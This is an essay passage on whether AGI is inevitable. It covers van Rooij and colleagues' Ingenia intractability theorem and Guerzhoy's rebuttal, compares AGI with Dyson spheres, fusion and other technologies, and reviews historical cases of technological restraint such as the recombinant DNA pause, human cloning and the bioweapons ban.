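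Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though without understanding what it said. Current LLMs do it far better. This is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith because they regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, although they could answer that fluent conversation falls short of mastery.

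In an earlier essay, *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argued that only a mathematical or logical proof could show that thinking is not computable, since computability is itself a mathematical property. No such proof has won general acceptance, so he sees no logical reason to expect failure. He is right about computability, but building AGI could still be infeasible, because a computable problem can take longer to solve than the universe will last.

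### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that AGI faces this difficulty. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, in which case some algorithm behaves like a person. But they deny that anyone could find such an algorithm by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that claims of AGI's inevitability are false.

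Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample as many examples of human behavior as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her task is called AI-by-Learning.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of behaviors that a person might display in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has enough memory for a program of length K. Given a way of sampling from the distribution D of situations and behaviors, she must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

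Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behavior picked at random would be humanlike, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat that chance. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d once n is large enough. Suppose n is 100, there are 1,024 possible behaviors, and a person might display 8 of them. A random choice would be humanlike 0.78 percent of the time. With δ(n) and ε(n) both equal to 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's algorithm would pass if its behavior were humanlike 0.79 percent of the time, and her method would need to produce such an algorithm only once in ten thousand attempts.

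The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 1,000, a method that takes n³ steps needs a billion steps, which a computer can finish in about a second, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹.

van Rooij and colleagues prove the theorem by way of an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a length limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

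- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k predicts y correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver must work out which case holds. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the extra term in the second case is about one in 10³⁰, so every short program does practically no better than guessing. Telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are almost as different as they could be. This follows from Hirahara's result, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and hardly any computer scientist believes that all those problems have fast methods.

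The link between the puzzle and Dr. Ingenia's task is a reduction, a way of using a solution to one problem to solve another:

1. Suppose that someone has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behavior", and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on samples to obtain a program, and test the program on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
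4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will sometimes find a program that beats chance, and repeating M enough times makes finding one almost certain. If no program beats chance, M can't find one that does. Repeating M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the puzzle is intractable. So the fast method M can't exist.

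If this applied to human behavior, no present or future technique could train a system to behave even slightly like a person across realistic situations. However much AI systems improved, they would remain "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". Van Rooij and colleagues extend the conclusion to large parts of human thought, such as language and reasoning. They add that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because a tractable way to build and combine them would be a tractable way to build the whole.

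They accept that, even then, AGI would remain possible in principle. The theorem is an objection to premise 2 of the argument from progress, that people can reach AGI by continuing to improve their machines. It covers only attempts to learn from samples of behavior. Someone who scanned a brain and copied its connections would use a different kind of information.

van Rooij and colleagues further argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That is too much to ask of a forecast. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play in chess takes exponential time as the board grows, so no tractable procedure exists for chess on boards of every size. A computer still beat the world champion in 1997, because a real board has 64 squares and the machine had only to outplay a person.

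### Guerzhoy's reply

A more basic problem with the proof, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the letter D stands for two things. D is the distribution of human behavior when van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 feeds the method M data from an arbitrary puzzle, although M was supposed to work only on data from people.

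The conclusion about AGI doesn't follow under either meaning. If D is human behavior, M may fail on the puzzle's data and still learn well from people, so the reduction fails. If D can be anything, the reduction works, but the theorem then concerns a method that can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s that no such method exists.

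Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if sound, would also apply to tasks that machines can already learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "AGI" with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labeled photographs, and prove that this is intractable too, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same substitution works for a trivial task, such as learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

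The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because the hardest problems of its type are. Some logic puzzles are easy because of their special structure, even though puzzles of their type are NP-hard in general. Human behavior has a lot of structure too. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the scenes people respond to contain objects with edges and surfaces. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, such as by giving her perfect data. But they also required her to learn from arbitrary distributions, which may have made her task harder than the real one, so their result isn't a lower limit on the difficulty of building AGI.

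Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to repairing the proof, including the need to define humanlike behavior precisely enough to prove theorems about it, which nobody has done. A defender might say that human behavior is so varied that it is almost arbitrary, but that claim would need its own proof.

The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some patterns over others. No method is best at every conceivable problem, but for any particular computable function a good method exists. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. Engineers may never discover a bias that suits human behavior as a whole, but no one has shown that they can't.

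Finally, a defender could look for a part of human behavior that can't be learned. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. But no person could either, so the machine's failure wouldn't matter. A useful proof would have to involve an unlearnable part of human behavior that people care about.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning can achieve AGI, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But there is evidence that human behavior is learnable. Children learn to act like the people around them within a couple of decades, so a learner with the right biases can do it. Evolution supplied those biases, and engineers might take a long time to find them again, but that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem.

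LLMs are more direct evidence. In the theorem's terms, a passage of human writing is a situation, and the word that comes next is a behavior. A random guess at the next word is right perhaps once in tens of thousands of tries, and even early language models did thousands of times better. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite test can refute it. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems don't meet the theorem's very low standard, which seems to be false for ordinary text.

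AGI also doesn't have to be humanlike in their sense. The best chess programs win with moves that hardly any person would consider. A machine that matched people's ability at virtually all cognitive tasks might do many of them differently than people do. Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate people wouldn't rule out such a machine.

### Difficulty, cost and time

The brain is a strong reason to think that AGI is physically possible, and none of these objections is a strong reason to doubt it. Davidson's starting weight of 10 percent on impossibility therefore looks high if "impossible" means that physics forbids AGI. It is more reasonable if "impossible" also covers a technology that physics permits but people never manage to develop, a case that Bostrom's completion conjecture allows for. The brain can't rule out that case, because it shows that a solution exists but not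 how to find it. Because of the selection effect, evolution's success is also a poor guide to how long the search should take.

The brain is more informative about running costs. At 20 watts, it uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, less than many household refrigerators. So human-level intelligence doesn't have to require a power station, though the first AGI might need one because engineers may not match the brain's efficiency. Efficiency matters for definitions like Davidson's, which require a machine to do each task at no greater cost than a human. A system that could do any job for a million dollars an hour would show that AGI is possible in the ordinary sense, but it would fail Davidson's test.

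Showing that AGI is possible also doesn't show when it will be built. Birds had already shown that flight was possible when Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flying machines in the 1480s, but the first powered airplane didn't fly until 1903. The emulation argument is compatible with AGI arriving in 2027 and with copying the brain taking several centuries, as Chalmers allows.

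## How does building AGI differ from building a Dyson sphere?

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that would surround a star and collect most of its light. It breaks no known law of physics, and technology keeps improving, yet few people call one inevitable. If physical possibility and technological progress were enough to guarantee AGI, they would also guarantee Dyson spheres. Anyone who is confident of AGI but not of Dyson spheres needs a further reason to treat them differently.

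### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to find alien civilizations that weren't sending signals. He reasoned that an industry growing by 1 percent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. By then it would need nearly all of its star's light. For building material, he suggested a planet the size of Jupiter. Dismantling it would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and its matter would form a layer two to three meters thick if spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance. The energy the inhabitants used would eventually have to leave as heat, so Dyson advised astronomers to look for dark objects that glow in the infrared.

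Dyson expected any intelligent species to live this way within a few thousand years of industrializing, "barring accidents". Like Chalmers's prediction about AI, this has a time limit and an exception. But Dyson explicitly declined to predict it for humans, and in 2008 he described the sphere as "a little joke", according to *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022). Astronomers have searched for Dyson spheres and found a few ambiguous candidates but confirmed none, so either industrial civilizations are rare or they don't all do what Dyson expected.

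A Dyson sphere probably couldn't be a solid shell. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) calculates that a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need a strength-to-weight ratio about seven times that of graphene, and even then it might buckle. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) concludes that a Dyson sphere must be a swarm of separate objects. The swarm would be difficult to keep in order, because collisions become harder to avoid as the objects grow larger and more numerous (*Ground to Dust*, 2025). However, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that suitably arranged reflectors could keep a swarm stable without active control. Physics seems to permit a Dyson sphere, at least if somebody maintains it.

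### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out a construction plan. Automated machines would mine Mercury, turn the material into thin mirrors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto generators, which would beam power back to Mercury to launch more mirrors. The plan makes several assumptions:

- The work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
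- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power.
- A tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Processing the material and putting it in orbit takes five years.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to about 3.9 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimeter thick. At that weight, one square kilometer of collectors in constant sunlight could power the lifting of enough material in a year for more than a hundred square kilometers of new ones, so the swarm would grow rapidly. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

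In the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman objects that the launch equipment would melt. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If every joule spent lifting rock also left a joule of heat behind, the lifting would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin. At 2,000 kelvin, near the melting point of much of the planet, it would take more than 800 years. Builders might speed this up by making thinner mirrors or by mining asteroids, which cool more easily. Heat would slow the plan down, but the objection doesn't show that it is impossible.

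Armstrong and Sandberg don't predict that anyone will carry out their plan. They think a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, but that this would be expensive and "unlikely to be attempted". They also assume that people will have AI and self-replicating machines first, because humans can eventually do whatever nature does. They are using the existence-proof argument for AGI as a step toward a Dyson sphere. If building a sphere requires AI that can run mines and factories unattended, a sphere can't be more likely than that kind of AI, which might fall short of AGI.

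### Theoretical applied science

Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, called this kind of study "theoretical applied science" in *Nanosystems* (1992). Bostrom describes it as using simulation and established physical laws to study systems that people may not yet be able to build. In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), Szabo stresses that its purpose is to find out what people could build, not to predict what they will. The method also has to rely on mature science, so Szabo excludes wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting, because they would depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

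Engineers can calculate the weight, orbit and temperature of a Dyson sphere's solar collectors, but they have no comparable theory of intelligence from which to design AGI. Simulating a brain comes closest, but it depends on unfinished neuroscience. People have plans for a Dyson sphere even though nobody has built one. General intelligence already exists in billions of people, but no plan for building it is sure to work.

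Even a sound plan for a technology is of little help in predicting when it will be built. Robin Hanson criticized Drexler on this point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, guessing that engineers had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. He pointed out that Drexler's calculations were equally consistent with progress slowing to a tenth of its current rate and taking millennia.

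The method has had successes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they were in use. Epoch AI concedes that it chose these examples because they worked out. Both technologies also had customers. The German military paid for the first rocket to reach space because it wanted a weapon, and broadcasters and telephone companies had an obvious use for satellites.

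Epoch AI's essay is the closest published comparison of AGI with Dyson spheres. Epoch AI argues there that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be for that AI to develop. The essay treats AGI as a possible route to a Dyson sphere and doesn't discuss why people should expect one more confidently than the other. Five differences help to explain why they should.

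### Five differences

The most familiar difference is that nature has produced general intelligence, in the human brain, but no known Dyson sphere. The lack of a natural example matters less to whether a Dyson sphere is possible than it might seem, because the physics of orbiting mirrors is well understood. But a working brain is evidence that the whole system functions, including parts nobody would have thought to include in a calculation.

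AI also makes money before it reaches human level. Szabo mentions the problem of a "product desert", a long stretch of development with nothing to sell. AI companies aren't in one, because they already have large revenues, even though they haven't built anything that everyone accepts as AGI.

The first parts of a solar swarm might also be profitable. Each collector would work without the others, and AI has created a demand for electricity that some companies hope to meet in orbit. O'Callaghan (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* that the startup Starcloud put a satellite the size of a small fridge, carrying an advanced AI chip, into orbit in November 2025. US regulators have since licensed a SpaceX constellation of a million satellites that could carry 175 gigawatts of AI computing, according to Heffernan (2026) in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*.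 But these satellites would orbit the Earth, and 175 gigawatts is less than one part in two quadrillion of the Sun's output. The product desert may come later, between the last satellite that someone on Earth will pay for and the first mine on Mercury. The public may not want even the early stages. CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) quotes an expert who warns that the satellites would be visible from everybody's backyard.

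The largest difference is in scale.

| | Power in watts | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 | About a trillionth |
| Very large AI data center | About 10⁹ | About 1/18,000 |
| All data centers in 2024, on average | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | About 1/380 |
| SpaceX's licensed constellation | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | About 1/100 |
| World energy use in 2013 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | About 21 trillion times |

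A very large AI data center uses as much power as 50 million brains, though this isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because the data center may be serving millions of people at once or training a model on more text than anyone could read. Even if AGI needed a thousand such data centers, it would use only about 6 percent of the world's energy. Dismantling Mercury for a Dyson swarm would take at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the world would use in about 3 billion years at the 2013 rate. The existing economy couldn't supply that much energy, so the swarm would have to power its own construction.

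There is also little demand for so much energy. If world energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time until it equals the Sun's output is

ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g).

This comes to about 3,100 years at 1 percent growth and 1,300 years at 2.4 percent. Employers already spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on wages, much of it for work that an AGI could do, so demand for AGI doesn't depend on future growth.

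AGI might considerably shorten the wait for a Dyson sphere. The Sun's output is about 44 doublings above current energy use. Epoch AI cites a design by Damon Binder for a solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labor could double within weeks. Growth like that would soon run out of room on Earth, but the calculation suggests that demand for a sphere could arise much sooner with AGI than without it.

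The last difference is how many groups could try. No government or company can currently mine another planet on a large scale. A few can work on frontier AI, but *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, so this difference is smaller than the others. It may grow, since computing tends to get cheaper and later developers can copy methods that already work. More groups should then be able to reach any given level of AI.

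### Fusion and nanotechnology

Controlled fusion shows that a process can occur in nature long before people can put it to practical use. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and by 1939 physicists understood roughly how. They reproduced fusion in a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and have been trying to build a power plant ever since, but no fusion plant yet sells power. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is scheduled to start using its full fuel mixture in 2039 and isn't designed to generate electricity.

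Part of the trouble with fusion is that the Sun is a poor model for a reactor. Its own gravity holds the fuel together, which no machine on Earth can imitate. It also burns very slowly, giving off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram on average, thousands of times less than the human body. The Sun shows that fusion is possible in an object 330,000 times as massive as the Earth, but engineers want it to work inside a building. The brain is a better model for AGI because it is already small, uses little power and can do the tasks in question.

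Fusion also lacks intermediate products. A reactor that produces half the power it consumes leaves no power to sell, so governments and patient investors have had to support the work for decades. An AI that can do half of a programmer's job is already worth paying for. Fusion has had a natural example and strong demand since the 1950s, and its slow progress suggests that those advantages aren't enough to make a technology arrive soon.

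Drexler's nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AGI. Living cells are full of molecular machines, so nature provides an example at exactly the right scale. In *Small, but Determined*, the historian Cyrus Mody (2004) describes how some advocates argued that nature's machines show such devices are possible, that scientific progress means people will inevitably learn to imitate them, and that the results will then transform the world. The usual argument for AGI is the same, with "brains" in place of "cells".

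Forty years after Drexler's first book, nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assemblers he described. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* finds that his proposals don't obviously break any physical law but face serious difficulties. It adds that engineers might apply the operating principles of cells to synthetic materials, a different technology from Drexler's rigid gears and bearings. An example in nature can show that a capability is possible without showing that a favored design for it will work. This is a reason for caution about any particular route to AGI, but not much of a reason to doubt that some route exists. Forty years is also too short to refute a claim about what people will eventually build.

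### Flight and space colonies

People had always been able to watch birds fly, so birds can't explain why powered flight arrived when it did. Light engines and careful experiments with gliders explain the timing much better. The Wright brothers paid for their work with the profits of a bicycle business, and within a few years they were selling aircraft to the US Army. Neither they nor their successors copied a bird's flapping wings. Flight is the most encouraging of these cases for AGI because it combined a natural example with small first steps and early buyers. But it is only one case, and people often choose it for the comparison because it succeeded.

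Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist and one of Drexler's mentors, proposed in the 1970s that people build colonies in space. The colonies would rotate to imitate gravity, and builders would use material launched from the Moon. In 1975, participants in a NASA study designed one for 10,000 people. O'Neill also had an answer to the product desert, since the colonists would earn their living by building satellites that beamed solar power to Earth. He thought the first colony might be ready before the end of the century. In a history of such "past futures", McCray (2012) says they achieved notoriety, if not success.

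O'Neill's plan broke no laws of physics, but it relied on very cheap launches, which the Space Shuttle didn't provide, and on selling electricity to customers who could get it for less on the ground. It also required an enormous investment in a lunar mine, a factory and housing for the workers before the first sale. AI developers, by contrast, have been able to raise money in stages, with each model helping to attract investors for the next.

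AI would lose this advantage if the step from current systems to AGI required several trillion dollars and offered no useful improvement until it was finished. It would then resemble O'Neill's colonies much more than it does now. Frontier AI already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a lot to raise on expected profits. But even a project costing trillions would be within reach of the world economy, unlike dismantling a planet to build a Dyson sphere.

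### Knowing how and building

Bostrom's completion conjecture seems to cover Dyson spheres too. Collecting most of a star's energy is surely an important capability and probably a basic one, so the conjecture, read literally, implies that people will one day be able to build a Dyson sphere, provided research doesn't effectively cease. Someone who uses the conjecture to argue for AGI can't consistently dismiss the sphere as fantasy, though they can reasonably say it will come much later. Many people who find the sphere absurd may only mean that it won't happen in the next few centuries.

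A more important difference arises after people obtain the capability. A civilization could know everything needed to build a Dyson sphere and still have nearly all the work ahead of it, and it might never have a reason to do that work. The gap between knowing how to build AGI and building it would probably be small, because developers generally find out whether a design works by building and training it. By the time they were sure they could make an AGI, they might already have one, and copying it would cost little compared with developing it. The conjecture is therefore a better guide to whether AGI will exist than to whether a Dyson sphere will.

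These differences mainly support premise 3 of the four-premise argument from progress, that improvement will continue for as long as it takes unless something stops it. AI research has paying customers, needs only a small share of the world's energy and can advance one product at a time. Nobody has to decide to build AGI for its own sake, whereas someone would have to begin the enormous project of building a Dyson sphere long before anyone needed the energy.

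The comparison gives less support to the other premises. Premise 1, that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible, has better evidence in one respect than the equivalent claim about a Dyson sphere, but the sphere is probably possible too, so this premise doesn't distinguish them. Premise 2, that people can reach AGI by continuing to improve their machines, may even be weaker than its equivalent for the sphere, whose designers know roughly what each stage would involve. Premise 4, that nothing will permanently stop the work, gets no clear support. The profits that keep AI research going also give companies and governments a reason to resist a ban, but the small number of companies at the frontier would make a ban easier to enforce.

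## Have societies given up technologies they could have built?

Premise 4 of the argument from progress, that nothing will permanently stop the work, raises the question of whether people ever turn down a technology that they could build and would find useful. Faster airliners and Dyson spheres are not examples of this, because airliners stopped getting faster when speed cost too much, and nobody has started a Dyson sphere because nobody needs one. If people never turned down useful technologies they could build, Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" would be a fair summary of history.

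The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in the Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that people have given up technologies they could have built many times. Lovely's examples include the 1970s pause in genetic engineering, human cloning, gene-edited babies, nuclear power, biological weapons, and the nuclear weapons programs that many countries started and then abandoned. These examples vary a great deal in strength. The genetic engineering pause lasted only months, few people wanted cloning, and some of the rules didn't hold.

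### The pause in DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying it might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying DNA, and the other joined self-copying DNA to the DNA of animal viruses.

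The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of it, issued its guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

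Researchers kept to the pause. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission in 1997, Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the pause and two known violations of the guidelines that came later. The first was in 1977, when a laboratory in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. The researcher destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The second was in 1980, when the physician Martin Cline deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He afterwards lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

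Lovely is right that biologists banned and then regulated these experiments, but the ban lasted about seven months. Regulators relaxed many of the rules as the dangers turned out to be small. Berg writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By 1983, human insulin made with the technology was already a commercial product (*Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology*, 1983).

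The scientists who stopped were worried about their own laboratories and expected to start again. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. Berg also doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, in which people had money at stake or disagreed about basic values.

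### Cloning and gene-edited children

Human reproductive cloning is a longer-lasting case. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Lovely adds that cloning a person has been technically possible for over a decade, which is plausible but untested. Researchers made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells. A team in Shanghai cloned two monkeys in 2018, but it had to place 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers, so anyone who tried this with people would have to expect many failed pregnancies.

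It is also unclear who would benefit from human cloning. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found it hard to think of an urgent medical reason to clone anyone, and suggested that a ban might mainly serve to thwart "an egocentric billionaire". In Chalmers's terms, disinclination has probably done as much as active prevention to stop human cloning.

Doctors already use gene editing to treat people with inherited diseases, but KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that those patients can still pass the mutations to their children. Editing the genes of embryos could prevent this, because the changes pass to later generations. Many couples can already avoid passing on a mutation by testing embryos and implanting a healthy one, so editing would mainly help those who have no healthy embryo to choose.

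In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the rule by using CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on human embryos, saying he aimed to make the children resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Mo Zhuangfei (2026) reports in *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* that He Jiankui said this January that the experiment had led to three healthy babies, though no independent body has examined them. Lovely cites the prison sentence as evidence of restraint. The sentence probably deters others, but the court imposed it after the babies were born.

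Research on embryos has meanwhile continued. In an experiment that began in 2020, the geneticist Dieter Egli and his colleagues used CRISPR to cut out a mutation that causes blindness. About half the embryos failed to repair the cut, and some suffered damage to a whole chromosome. This year the same group tried base editing, a newer method that does not cut both strands of the DNA, and changed two genes without such widespread damage. Some embryos still had the change in only some of their cells, and Egli warned that the method is not ready for patients. But The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) notes that base editing may make engineered embryos possible. Much of the case against gene-edited babies has been that the procedure is unsafe, and that objection weakens as the methods improve.

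### Resisted temptations

Lovely chose examples to support an argument, while AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tried to be more systematic. It defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Researchers looked for possible cases, picked promising ones and answered a standard set of questions about each, including how much value people gave up and why.

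AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group investigated and about a dozen that it didn't, such as using nuclear explosions in construction. One of the three is geoengineering, in particular spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The group estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

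The third case is nuclear power, which Lovely also cites. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. It also estimates that such restrictions cost some countries billions or tens of billions of dollars a year and cause thousands of deaths from air pollution, because those countries burn coal instead.

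AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms are especially powerful when regulators can enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. A small scientific community can also hold a field back at an early stage. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

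Limits on use can also slow development. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build them.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the people who could have pursued these technologies might not have gained much, which is an important weakness in its evidence. An earlier vaccine would have been extremely valuable to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that value, so its incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The researchers also looked specifically for promising cases of restraint, so their results can show that restraint happens but not how often.

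Nuclear power is also a technology that only some countries have refused. France kept its reactors and is one of about thirty countries that operate them today. Even a country that refuses nuclear power can reverse that decision. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase it out and repealed the law in 2025.

### Banned and abandoned weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) count 188 member states and report no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They also note that the treaty has no system for checking compliance.

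The Soviet Union took advantage of this by joining the treaty and then secretly expanding its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Imperiale and Casadevall don't mention any of this, but it matters for Lovely's argument because the ban on developing the weapons failed in one of the world's two most powerful countries, even though the norm against using them has held between states.

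Nuclear weapons programs are harder to hide, and the record of restraint is better. Most of the world's "roughly three-dozen" programs ended without a bomb, although Lovely writes that many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared every country able to build one would do so. Lovely credits this outcome largely to diplomacy such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The exact number depends on what counts as a program. For instance, Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* includes a correction to a guest's listing of Spain, for which the evidence is only anecdotal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

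Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several others that gave up their own programs rely on American weapons for protection, so they kept some of the bomb's benefits. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on abolition at a 1986 summit in Reykjavik, and the number of warheads has since fallen by more than 80 percent. Even if they had agreed to scrap every warhead, people would still have known how to make them.

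### Would anyone have built the bomb without the war?

Lovely also uses the atomic bomb as evidence that inventions depend on circumstances. The United States rushed to build it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. Lovely quotes Philip Zelikow, a historian who led the 9/11 Commission, as saying that without the wartime American program it isn't clear "when or possibly even if an atomic bomb ever is built".

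Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, reached a different conclusion from Zelikow, though he wasn't replying to him. When an interviewer asked whether the bomb might never have existed without the war, Rhodes called it "essentially inevitable", but said it might have taken longer (Patel, *Richard Rhodes*). The discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 was public, and physicists quickly saw what it implied. Britain, France, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all began to look into it. Two refugee physicists in Britain estimated that a factory to produce the necessary uranium would cost no more than a battleship, and argued that the only protection against such a bomb was to have one too.

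The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing about a different question, gives some support to Zelikow on timing. By early 1941, the American committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. British scientists then persuaded US officials that it would be much easier than they had thought. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without their intervention.

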